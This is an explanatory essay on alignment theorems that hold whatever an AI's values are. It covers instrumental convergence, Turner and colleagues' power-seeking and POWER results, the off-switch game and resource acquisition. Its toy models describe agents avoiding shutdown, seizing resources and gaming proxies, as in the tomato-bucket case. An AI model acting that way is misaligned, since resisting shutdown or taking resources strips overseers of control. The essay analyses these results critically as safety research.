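# Alignment results that hold whatever values an AI system has

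## What it means for a result to hold for any values

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial agents to pursue what people want them to pursue. Much of the research concerns particular systems, in which developers find behaviour they did not intend and try to correct it through further training or other changes. A smaller body of theory contains theorems that each cover a whole class of goals, so a reader can apply them to a system without knowing which of those goals it has. Such a theorem is a *value-agnostic result*.

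Such results concern what we can say about an AI system before we know what it values. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the hope that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals (the things it values for their own sake) may still be able to predict some of its intermediate goals, provided the agent is minimally competent at matching means to ends.

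In 2026, developers often do not know what values an AI system has. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests. The model misbehaved less on that test but did no better on separate audits that the training did not cover, so the improved score did not establish how it would behave elsewhere. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A theorem that holds for any values does not depend on evidence from tests or written reasoning. It does depend on assumptions about how the system chooses and the environment it acts in, and most of the disputes are about those assumptions.

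### A robot with four places to end up

For example, a robot in a hallway can either accept shutdown or walk to a junction, where it can enter a kitchen, a workshop or a charging dock. It stays off once shut down and stays in whichever room it enters, so there are four end states: Off, Kitchen, Workshop and Dock.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, in which an agent collects reward over time. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) begins with an MDP that has no rewards, then holds the environment fixed and lets the rewards vary. This is necessary for a result that holds whatever the agent's values are.

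An *objective* is whatever ranks outcomes for an agent. It can be a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and gives the agent that number for every step it spends there, or a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each final outcome. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The robot has two actions in the hallway and three at the junction, so it has six policies. Three of them end in Off and differ only in what the robot would do at the junction, which it never reaches.

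To compare policies one has to say how much later rewards count. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ to the power *t* of its face value. The value of a policy is the sum of all the rewards it collects, weighted in this way, and an *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats. Suppose the Kitchen pays 1 per step, Off pays 0.5 and everything else pays nothing. Shutdown takes one step and the kitchen takes two, so

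- accepting shutdown is worth 0.5 × γ/(1 − γ),
- going to the kitchen is worth γ²/(1 − γ).

The kitchen gives a higher discounted return than shutdown exactly when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 8.1 for the kitchen and 4.5 for shutdown. At γ = 0.4, they are about 0.27 and 0.33, so the optimal robot allows shutdown. The reward function is the same in both cases, so anyone making a claim about "all reward functions" also has to state which discount rates it covers.

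When outcomes are uncertain, the usual standard is *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the Kitchen has a utility of 1, the Dock 0.6 and the other two end states 0, and the kitchen door jams half the time, leaving the robot stuck in the workshop. Trying for the kitchen then has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the dock's 0.6, so an expected-utility maximiser heads for the dock. Tarsney works with agents of this type and concedes that this is a substantive assumption. However, it concerns what instrumental rationality is, and it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Value-agnostic results typically leave the goal open but assume a good deal about competence.

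The *true objective* is what the robot's designer wants, and a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. Suppose the designer wants coffee from the kitchen but cannot put this wish into the machine directly, and instead rewards the robot for the weight on its tray. Coffee weighs something, but the bricks in the workshop weigh more, so the optimal policy for the proxy is to bring bricks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a real case in which an agent's reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes were visible. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

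"Unknown values" can mean that an observer does not know what the system is optimising, or that the observer does not know, or cannot write down, what the designer wanted. Some theorems range over the system's objective, some over the designer's, and some over pairs of the two. It helps to check which kind a theorem is before applying it.

### Four forms of claim that look alike

People loosely describe results of at least four different logical forms as holding "whatever the values". The forms differ in what would refute a result and in how much it lets us predict.

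Some results hold for every objective in a defined class. For example, free information never lowers the expected value of an agent's best decision, provided the agent does not care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and other agents cannot see what it knows. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives this standard result and its conditions in a footnote. An agent with a final goal of staying ignorant of some fact falls outside the class. A single counterexample would refute a claim of this form, so its author has to define the class carefully.

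**For most objectives.** Suppose the robot in the hallway is very patient, with γ close to 1, its rewards for the four end states are all different, and an observer has no reason to connect any reward with any particular end state. Off then has the highest reward in one case out of four, and in the other three the optimal policy is to walk on. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general theorem, that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The theorem is consistent with exceptions, such as a robot that is rewarded only for Off and shuts down at once. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, "most" needs a definition, and Turner and colleagues define it by permutation, swapping rewards among outcomes.

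A result can hold for any prior over objectives, where a prior is a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to press the switch. The robot aims to serve the human's utility but is unsure how good its plan is for the human. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, whatever it believes about the plan. Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth −1.1 on average and switching off is worth 0, while waiting is worth 0.9 because the human stops the plan if it is bad.

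In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot's beliefs vary freely but hold its aim fixed, so their result doesn't cover every objective. For example, it doesn't cover a robot built to win at chess, with no interest in the human's utility. The prior in that game belongs to the robot, whereas the distributions over reward functions in Turner and colleagues' work can represent what an outside observer believes about the agent. A claim about most objectives need not hold under every observer's prior. An observer who is certain that the robot's reward function favours Off should predict shutdown with probability 1, so the three-in-four figure is no use to them.

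Any behaviour maximises some objective. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. The same group's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with discussing the point that no observed history of behaviour is inconsistent with maximising some utility function.

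A claim of this last form is true but yields no predictions. People go wrong when they treat it as one of the others, arguing that because every agent maximises some utility function, agents will gather resources or resist shutdown. The twitching creature also maximises a utility function, and it does neither. To make a prediction, we have to narrow the class of objectives, for instance to those that rank where the agent ends up and not the exact sequence of movements by which it got there. That restriction may well be reasonable for systems that people train on results, but it is an extra premise that has to be justified separately.

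### Basic drives and convergent goals

The idea that one could predict an AI system's behavior without knowing its goal entered the field largely through the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

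The reasoning starts from expected utility. In his conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person drives in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards, and others can exploit the pattern. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and so would come to act like a rational economic agent with a definite utility function. Omohundro then asked what that agent would do if its only goal were to play chess. A robot that is off plays no chess, so shutdown has very low utility for it and it will act to prevent being shut down. He told the audience, "I don't care what the goal is," and chose chess to show that a harmless goal gives no protection.

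The first half of this argument is more general than the second. Any system that avoids circular preferences has some utility function, and so does the twitching creature. But the robot resists shutdown because its goal is to play chess, which it can do only while running. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes this dependence explicit by stating the argument as a conditional: if the goal is good chess, and being off means no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. The matching condition for the robot in the hallway is that it prefers some room to Off. Omohundro did not count how many goals meet this condition, so it could hold for nearly all goals or only for the ones that come readily to mind. He did allow for exceptions, such as a system that might change its own utility function to make a threat of retaliation credible or to free the storage taken up by parts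 it never expects to use.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. One of them, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. For example, a brilliant agent might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis is about what is possible, not how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal. It implies that we can't infer that a system has decent values from the fact that it is very clever, though many people find that inference natural.

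The *instrumental convergence thesis* restores some predictability. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will pursue. Its designers may have successfully given it a goal they chose, it may be a copy of a human mind that has inherited that person's motives, or the observer may reason from means that would serve almost any end. Only the last is available to someone who knows nothing about the agent's final goal. Bostrom's candidates for such means are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He dislikes calling these "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge, and he notes that filing a tax return is a convergent goal for people in modern societies though nobody has a drive to do it. He also limits the thesis to predicting an agent's intermediate goals, not the particular actions it will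 take to reach them.

In stating the thesis, Bostrom writes that attaining certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that getting from one to the other is much harder than it looks. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The step also assumes that an AI system is well described as optimising goals. An argument for catastrophe needs the further claim that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

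Part of the bank-robbery objection doesn't apply to the formal models, because a single utility function covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples. A person who abhors robbery ranks outcomes that include one very low. The remaining objection is that rankings with human scruples are probably a tiny minority of all possible rankings, so a theorem about most rankings may be a poor guide to a system whose developers were aiming for that minority, especially if such developers often succeed.

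Someone judging a system whose values are unknown will want to know whether it is likely to keep its options open and gather power, and how hard it can safely optimise a proxy, if at all. They will also want to know how much of what people value can be specified, or learned from their behaviour, and whether anyone can build an agent that accepts being switched off before settling what else the agent will want.

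## Choosing the class of objectives and the meaning of "most"

Whether an unknown system is likely to keep its options open depends partly on which objectives we count and how we count them. We can't just compare how many objectives favour each act, because Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many of the desires a superintelligent agent could have favour each one.

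### Six ways to value three outcomes

Suppose an agent can choose shutdown, a cherry or an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign the numbers.

| Shutdown | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

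Shutdown is best in two assignments and survival in four. In either assignment that puts shutdown on top, exchanging the values of shutdown and the cherry puts the cherry on top, and exchanging those of shutdown and the apple puts the apple on top. Each of the two assignments therefore yields two in which survival is best, and all four are different. Utilities of 1000, 1 and 0 would give the same count, since only their order matters.

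The six assignments form an *orbit*, the set of all versions of an objective that we get by swapping which outcomes receive which values. Turner and colleagues use orbits to define "most". One option beats another for most reward functions if, ignoring ties, at least as many members of every orbit favour it as favour the alternative.

This definition is demanding because it must hold "in every orbit". An average over all objectives could hide some families in which shutdown is usually optimal, and a designer might hope to work inside one of those. A theorem that holds in every orbit rules such families out. But "at least as many" allows a tie, so the theorem may guarantee only half of an orbit. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised that figure to at least three-quarters for one toy environment. They suggest that in a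 larger environment such as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

The swapping argument also requires that the agent can reach each outcome separately. Suppose an agent that survives gets only a coin flip between the cherry and the apple. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, shutdown is better in two of the six possible assignments, survival is better in two, and two are ties. With 10, 9 and 0, shutdown is better in four of the six. Whether survival is better in most assignments therefore depends on the options available in the environment as well as on how we count.

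### What the objective ranks

The agent with the fruit cares about outcomes. An objective could instead rank complete *histories*, records of every action the agent took and everything it observed. If we allow any ranking of histories, the class includes a utility function tailored to each behaviour, like the one the twitching creature maximises. In Rohin Shah's version, the creature is a robot, which we can picture as a random number generator connected to motors. Over many steps, its utility function must give the robot 0 forever after any departure from its actual policy. Otherwise, a different robot might break the policy once to stay alive and collect more utility later.

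*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the point to every object in the universe. But it also argues that if it is a good idea to model an agent as a maximiser, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person modelling it. Modelling the twitching robot this way doesn't seem to be a good idea, because we have to know its twitches before we can write down its utility function.

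Shah's argument shows that strange objectives exist, but they could still be rare. Turner calculated how common they are in a small model. An agent looks at a picture of four black or white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it stays alive. The table compares these two opening moves for three classes of objective.

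| What the objective ranks | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Share of each orbit favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories of actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Half, leaving ties aside |
| Histories of observations only | 1 | 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹ | At least all but one part in about 3 × 10²⁹ |
| States, by average reward per step | 1 | 16 | At least 16 in 17 |

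(The last two rows count ties in favour of survival.)

In this model the dead agent still issues commands, although they have no effect. A history that includes actions records those commands, so there are as many possible histories after death as after survival. We can pair them off and swap their values, which turns every objective that favours dying into one that favours surviving, and vice versa. Neither kind of objective can therefore be in the majority, so Turner finds no general tendency to favour survival in this class.

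Leaving the actions out changes the result, because the dead agent then has only one possible sequence of pictures, while the survivor can bring about an enormous number. The best sequence is very likely to be one of the survivor's. Rewards attached to states have a weaker effect. When the agent maximises average reward per step and the last picture stays in place forever, only that picture matters, and the survivor has sixteen to choose from.

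A similar effect appears in chess. Programmers gave a chess engine a random evaluation function, which assigns an arbitrary number to each position, and had it play against itself at different search depths. The version that searched deeper consistently won. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest number, so the deeper search tended to choose moves that left it more legal moves later, which is also useful in real chess. An engine that looks only at the position right after its own move has no such tendency.

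Consistent preferences can therefore be evidence of a pull towards survival only if we know they are about outcomes, because consistency over histories of actions and observations doesn't help us predict which move an agent will make. The case for the outcome-based class rests on how people build AI systems. Training that scores results will tend to remove a policy of going in circles, even if some utility function over histories rates circles highly. AI Impacts similarly argues, in reply to Shah, that pressures on agents and their makers still favour coherence. These arguments don't settle which particular goals are compatible with a system's training.

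### Probabilities and simplicity

Counting within an orbit gives every member equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. A forecast requires an estimate of how likely each objective is.

Gallow uses a probability distribution over Sia's desires. A desire function assigns a number to each way the world could be, and Gallow treats the numbers as random. He then asks whether Sia, given *n* acts to choose from, has a better than 1-in-*n* chance of choosing a particular one. Tarsney takes the same approach with "randomly generated" utility functions. The approach has the advantage of yielding the probability of an act, which an observer can weigh against other evidence, but its weakness is that somebody has to choose the distribution. In reply to critics of his choice, Gallow asks which distribution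 they would use instead.

The orbit count and the probability agree, for example, when the values of shutdown, cherry and apple are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Swapping the labels then leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit, and whatever holds for most of the orbit holds for it. Shutdown has a one-in-three chance of being best, which matches the two cases out of six.

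The orbit theorem can hold even when an observer's knowledge of the agent makes survival unlikely. Suppose an observer believes there is an 80% chance that the agent likes shutdown best, and a 10% chance each for the cherry and the apple. Relabelling the outcomes produces two other sets of beliefs, in which the 80% goes to the cherry or to the apple. Survival is more likely than shutdown in two of the three sets, so the theorem holds, but the observer still has good reason to predict shutdown.

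A third approach gives simple objectives more weight, because people rarely specify an objective as a long list of unrelated numbers. A *simplicity prior* halves an objective's weight for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that computes it. This is probably closer to how real objectives arise than a random draw, but it can reverse the result of counting objectives. Suppose an objective that favours shutdown takes 10 bits, and each of its two partners that favour survival takes 14. The objective that favours shutdown then has eight times its partners' combined weight.

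The swapping argument offers some protection here. We can compute a partner by running the program for the original objective and then applying the swap. If describing the swap takes *k* extra bits, the partner must have at least about 2⁻ᵏ of the original's weight. So no simplicity prior can give weight to objectives that favour shutdown while giving none to their partners. However, this minimum may be tiny, because the description may have to include a model of the whole environment so that the program can find a suitable swap. Even 100 bits would bring the minimum below 10⁻³⁰ of the original's weight.

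Having a huge number of partners doesn't help much either. Picking out one swap from *N* takes about log₂ *N* bits, which divides each partner's guaranteed weight by about *N*. Adding up the weights of all *N* partners only cancels that division, so a majority of 10²⁹ to one within an orbit need not be a majority under a simplicity prior. Turner expects the true weight to be far above the guaranteed minimum, because many objectives that favour survival probably have short programs. The bound doesn't establish this, but it seems plausible to me for rich environments.

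### Designers do not draw at random

Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will actually make. If every desirable reward function has many undesirable relabellings, that shows at most that designers should use some judgement. They may find it hard to choose well, but Thorstad points out that this claim needs a separate argument.

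A related objection is that realistic objectives may not be *closed under permutation*, meaning that swapping the values of outcomes can produce an objective that nobody would write down. Designers usually reward a few measurable features. Suppose the reward for the robot in the hallway equals the weight on its tray, which is 0 when it is off or at the dock, 1 for coffee in the kitchen and 5 for bricks in the workshop. The orbit of this reward function has twelve members, and Off is best in three of them. But only two of the twelve can depend on tray weight alone, because any such reward must value Off and the dock equally. Both favour staying on, so here the restriction strengthens the tendency towards survival. A reward based on whether the robot obeys its off switch could easily have the opposite effect, so we can't predict the restriction's effect without knowing the features.

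Turner replies to the charge of randomness that the theorems are about orbits and don't assume anyone draws an objective at random. They hold for any starting objective, including one a designer has chosen with great care, and Turner and colleagues stress that they apply even when we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimise. This answers the complaint that the results depend on a uniform distribution, but it leaves open which member of the orbit a designer will end up with. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find members of the orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

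The size of this gap depends on how often designers get the objective wrong and what kinds of mistakes they make. Suppose a designer wants shutdown to rank above the cherry and the apple, and succeeds nine times out of ten. In the remaining cases, the utilities are assigned to the outcomes at random. The agent then prefers survival with a probability of 0.1 × 4/6, or about 7%. Even if almost every member of the orbit favoured survival, the probability would rise only to about 10%, because it can't exceed the designer's error rate. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be random relabellings. A designer who wants coffee but rewards tray weight has made an error with a definite structure, and we can't learn how common such errors are by counting permutations.

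## Checking whether most goals favour keeping options open

The agent that chose among shutdown, a cherry and an apple survived in most assignments because survival led to two outcomes and shutdown to only one. Turner and colleagues extended this reasoning to a large class of Markov decision processes in the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. To do so, they had to define what counts as an option and when one set of options is larger than another.

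### Options as lists of visits

In this theory, an option is a policy's *visit distribution*, which lists how many steps the agent can expect to spend in each state, with later steps discounted as before. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts in the hallway. Accepting shutdown gives 1 for the hallway and 9 for Off. Going to the kitchen gives 1 for the hallway, 0.9 for the junction and 8.1 for the kitchen. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10.

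To get a policy's value, we multiply each entry in its visit distribution by the reward of the corresponding state and add up the results. So two policies with the same visit distribution are equally good under every reward function that depends only on states. The robot's six policies give only four visit distributions, one for each end state.

An option is *non-dominated* if, for some reward function and some discount rate, it is strictly better than every other option. The main example in Turner and colleagues includes a room with two states, where the agent can stay in either one or move between them. Alternating between them forever is a dominated option, since settling in the better state is always at least as good. The proofs can leave out dominated options, so an environment doesn't count as offering more options just because the agent can alternate like this.

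### How much control a state gives

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V\* is the value of the best policy starting from *s*, and E is the average over a probability distribution on reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward that the agent can't affect because it is already in *s*. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

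Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects the same reward forever, so POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent in the two-state room can settle in the better state, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues also consider a pair of states in which the agent can stay only in the first, so it can use the second at most every other step. The POWER of the first state is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

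For the robot, Off has a POWER of 1/2 and the junction, with its three rooms, has 3/4. A state with *n* end states one step away has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1), so a junction with 99 rooms would have 0.99. The 96 extra rooms add 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 difference between Off and the original junction. A small difference in POWER can therefore correspond to a large difference in the number of outcomes an agent can reach.

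Easily reversed moves barely change a patient agent's POWER. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.01. A single move can change POWER greatly only if the agent can't immediately undo it, as with shutdown.

In a deterministic world, *empowerment*, an older measure of control, is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can observe itself reaching in *n* steps. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which this number alternates between odd and even *n*, so empowerment does not converge as *n* grows, whereas POWER does converge as γ approaches 1.

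However, POWER assumes that the agent plays optimally. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that a player has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues raise this problem and suggest a variant based on the best policy the agent knows about. POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. If, with certainty, only the dead end gives any reward, it has the highest POWER of all. This is why the theorems compare states across whole orbits rather than under one distribution.

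### Matching each objective with a partner

Suppose we add a porch to the robot's building, where a robot that accepts shutdown spends one step before going to Off. Shutdown now takes two steps, the same number as reaching a room.

One set of options *contains a copy of* another if we can relabel the states, swapping some in pairs, so that every option in the second set becomes an option in the first. Here we swap the porch with the junction and Off with the kitchen. The route "hallway, porch, Off forever" becomes "hallway, junction, kitchen forever", which the robot can take if it walks on. By walking on, the robot can also reach the workshop and the dock, which have no counterpart among its shutdown options.

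If a reward function makes shutdown strictly better than walking on, the same swap of rewards exchanges the values of shutdown and the kitchen route. The kitchen route is then better than shutdown. Walking on is also better than shutdown, because having the workshop and dock as further options can't make walking on worth less than the kitchen route. Swapping again restores the original reward function, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. In every orbit, therefore, at least as many reward functions favour walking on as favour shutdown.

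The general proof has the same structure. Let *small*(R) be the value of the best option in the smaller set under reward function R, let *large*(R) be the value of the best option in the larger set, and let R′ be R after the swap. If *small*(R) is greater than *large*(R), then

*small*(R′) ≤ *large*(R) < *small*(R) ≤ *large*(R′).

We assumed the middle inequality. The outer two hold because the larger set contains a copy of everything in the smaller one. So swapping the rewards reverses the preference. Turner and colleagues use a similar argument for POWER, with averages over reward functions instead of single values.

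The result holds at every discount rate, provided the agent can enter either branch only by taking the action that leads to it. For the POWER comparison, the agent must also be unable to return to its starting point after choosing the smaller branch. If at least one of the extra options is non-dominated, the majority is strict in some orbits.

Turner gave an everyday example in an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. Before going shopping, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you hate them. Saying you hate them rules out the lift and changes nothing else, so for most shopping goals it isn't better than asking for the lift.

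If we remove the porch, the copy is no longer exact. Shutdown now puts the robot in Off after one step, but every route to a room includes a step at the junction, and no relabelling can remove that step. The theorem therefore no longer applies to the robot at γ = 0.9 or γ = 0.4, although walking on may still be best for most reward functions. In the interview, Turner called the need for an exact copy "a pretty delicate graphical requirement".

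### Where a patient agent ends up

The extra step doesn't matter to an agent that maximises average reward per step over an endless future, because only long-run behaviour affects that average. Turner and colleagues describe this behaviour by the share of time the agent spends in each state. The robot has four such long-run distributions: all its time in Off, in the kitchen, in the workshop or at the dock.

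The main theorem compares two sets of long-run distributions, D and D′. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and the agent's other non-dominated long-run distributions visit none of the states that D and D′ visit. Then, leaving aside the members of each orbit for which both sets contain an optimal choice, D contains one for at least as many members as D′ does.

A corollary applies this to any single state where the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach another such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the first state. The proof swaps the two states' rewards, as in the hallway.

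The corollary covers only where the agent stays, not the states it passes through. A robot crossing a room could pass through the exact centre even though few reward functions would have it stop there for good. Shutdown is different because the model treats it as a terminal state, which the agent can't leave. An agent that will end up elsewhere must never enter it, so most reward functions give a patient agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

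Suppose the robot can end up in Off or in any of 99 other end states, and every state has a different reward. Off has the highest end-state reward in 1% of the orbit, so shutdown is best in those cases. This figure comes from counting the cases directly, but the corollary guarantees only that shutdown won't be best for a majority of the orbit.

The count also depends on the rewards being different. If 60 of the 100 end states gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave 0, Off would be among the best choices in 60% of the orbit. In those cases it would be tied with 59 others, so the robot would lose no reward by accepting shutdown but would have no reason to prefer it.

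Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to a position in Pac-Man where a ghost catches the player if it moves left. Dying there leads to one game-over screen, while the other directions can lead to thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for a patient player not to go left, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring. Many of the other outcomes are themselves game-over screens from later in the game, so the result predicts that the player will avoid dying immediately, though it may well die later.

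This depends on each game-over screen showing the final position of the board. Filan asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner answered that players maximising average reward would not necessarily tend to stay alive. If every game eventually reaches that screen, its reward determines the long-run average no matter when the player dies. He agreed that average reward is a poor model of a far-sighted agent in this case and suggested using a discount rate close to 1. When applying the theorem to a real system, it therefore helps to check whether the model treats everything that could follow shutdown as a single state.

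The rewards determine how close to 1 the discount rate must be. When the reward was 1 in the Kitchen and 0.5 in Off, the robot walked on if γ was above 0.5. If the reward in Off is 0.99, γ has to be above 0.99. No single discount rate below 1 makes the average-reward calculation correct for all reward functions.

### Five conditions to check

Before applying the average-reward theorem to a choice between two actions, a reader should check that:

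1. the environment is a finite MDP and the agent can see which state it is in;
2. the reward depends on states;
3. the agent follows an optimal policy;
4. the long-run options after one action contain an exact copy of those after the other;
5. the two sets of long-run options have no states in common.

The agent may not be able to see its state. Suppose someone shuffles the rooms behind three identical doors every morning, so the robot can't tell which door leads to the kitchen. The four end states have rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 0 in some order. If the robot walks on, it enters a random room, so its expected reward is the average of the three rooms' rewards. Off beats that average when its reward is 10, 9 or 8, so the robot walks on only when Off's reward is 0. Shutdown is therefore best in three-quarters of the orbit, but it would be best in only one-quarter if the robot could choose its room.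 Tarsney replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree and allows any utility function over final outcomes, but his results belong with the problem of predicting particular choices.

In the four-pixel model, most objectives no longer favoured survival once they could depend on the agent's actions as well as what it saw. In the interview, Turner suggested that agents that grade their actions without regard to consequences show no instrumental convergence unless we make further assumptions.

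The third condition fails for most trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* notes that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and proposes a weaker condition instead.

Small amounts of randomness can break the fourth condition. Suppose each door has a 1% chance of sending the robot into the next room along. Choosing the kitchen then gives a 99% chance of reaching the kitchen and a 1% chance of reaching the workshop, and no relabelling turns the certainty of Off into that mixture. With rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 0, the robot still walks on in three cases out of four, but the theorem no longer guarantees a majority. Turner suspects that a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold if one transition probability changed by 0.0001. The 2021 paper leaves such "almost similar" cases to future work. This limitation matters in practice because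 real environments rarely have exact symmetries.

The last condition can fail even when one action clearly gives the agent more POWER. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with uniform random rewards in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first state offers every long-run option that the second does, plus one more. Yet going to the first state is optimal with probability only 1/3.

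A street with three houses produces the same numbers. A very patient agent at the gate can enter the first house or go straight to the second. From any house it can stay put or move on to the next, but it can never go back. The first house has more POWER because the agent can reach all three houses from there. But the agent should go there only if the first house is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time, because otherwise it is a detour. The two branches overlap, since the agent can reach the second and third houses either way.

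On AXRP, Turner illustrated a detour with a teleporter that can take you anywhere on Earth except one place. Upgrading it to reach that place too would increase your power, but the upgrade takes a moment, and for almost every destination it's better just to go. The example counts against a simple reading of the paper's title, because most goals don't favour collecting every available option, though they may favour keeping options open at a fork.

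Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because an intact vase leaves more options. But an agent that spares the vase now can still break it later. If the vase is broken in half of the possible end states and each end state has a different reward, a patient agent ends up with a broken vase for half of the reward functions in the orbit. We can't infer from the theorem that an agent will leave things as people want them.

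Shutdown usually meets the fifth condition, since an agent that is off can't reach anything else. So if the other conditions hold, the best-supported prediction is that agents will avoid immediate shutdown. The prediction that agents will accumulate resources at other people's expense has less support. Turner and colleagues offer it as a conjecture and write that they don't yet have a formal understanding of when agents that seek POWER disempower others. Turner told Filan that the paper by itself shouldn't much change anyone's view of real-world risk from AI, because it assumes optimal policies and full observability. Thorstad goes further and argues that the theorem doesn't support the claim that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe.

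### Taking resources from a region the agent does not care about

Resources need a different model, and one appeared several years before the work on orbits. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to express Omohundro's drives mathematically. They ask what an agent will do in a part of the world that its objective ignores, rather than counting objectives.

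In the model, the world consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it assigns there from a shared pool. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect one another only through this pool, which can include technology as well as energy and matter. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it gives to each region's final state, and the agent follows a plan that maximizes this sum. It is *indifferent* to a region if all the region's final states have the same utility.

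A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that may need resources to get started but doesn't use them up, and that produces something new. One example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. The first theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If a cheap lunch is available there and needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, then some optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is a weak result, because another optimal plan may leave the region alone.

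The second theorem covers every optimal plan. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without drawing on this one. If a cheap lunch in the region would provide the resources for a plan that gets more than *u* elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. A plan that takes nothing from the region can get at most *u* elsewhere, and the region contributes the same utility whatever happens to it, so the plan that uses the region's resources is better.

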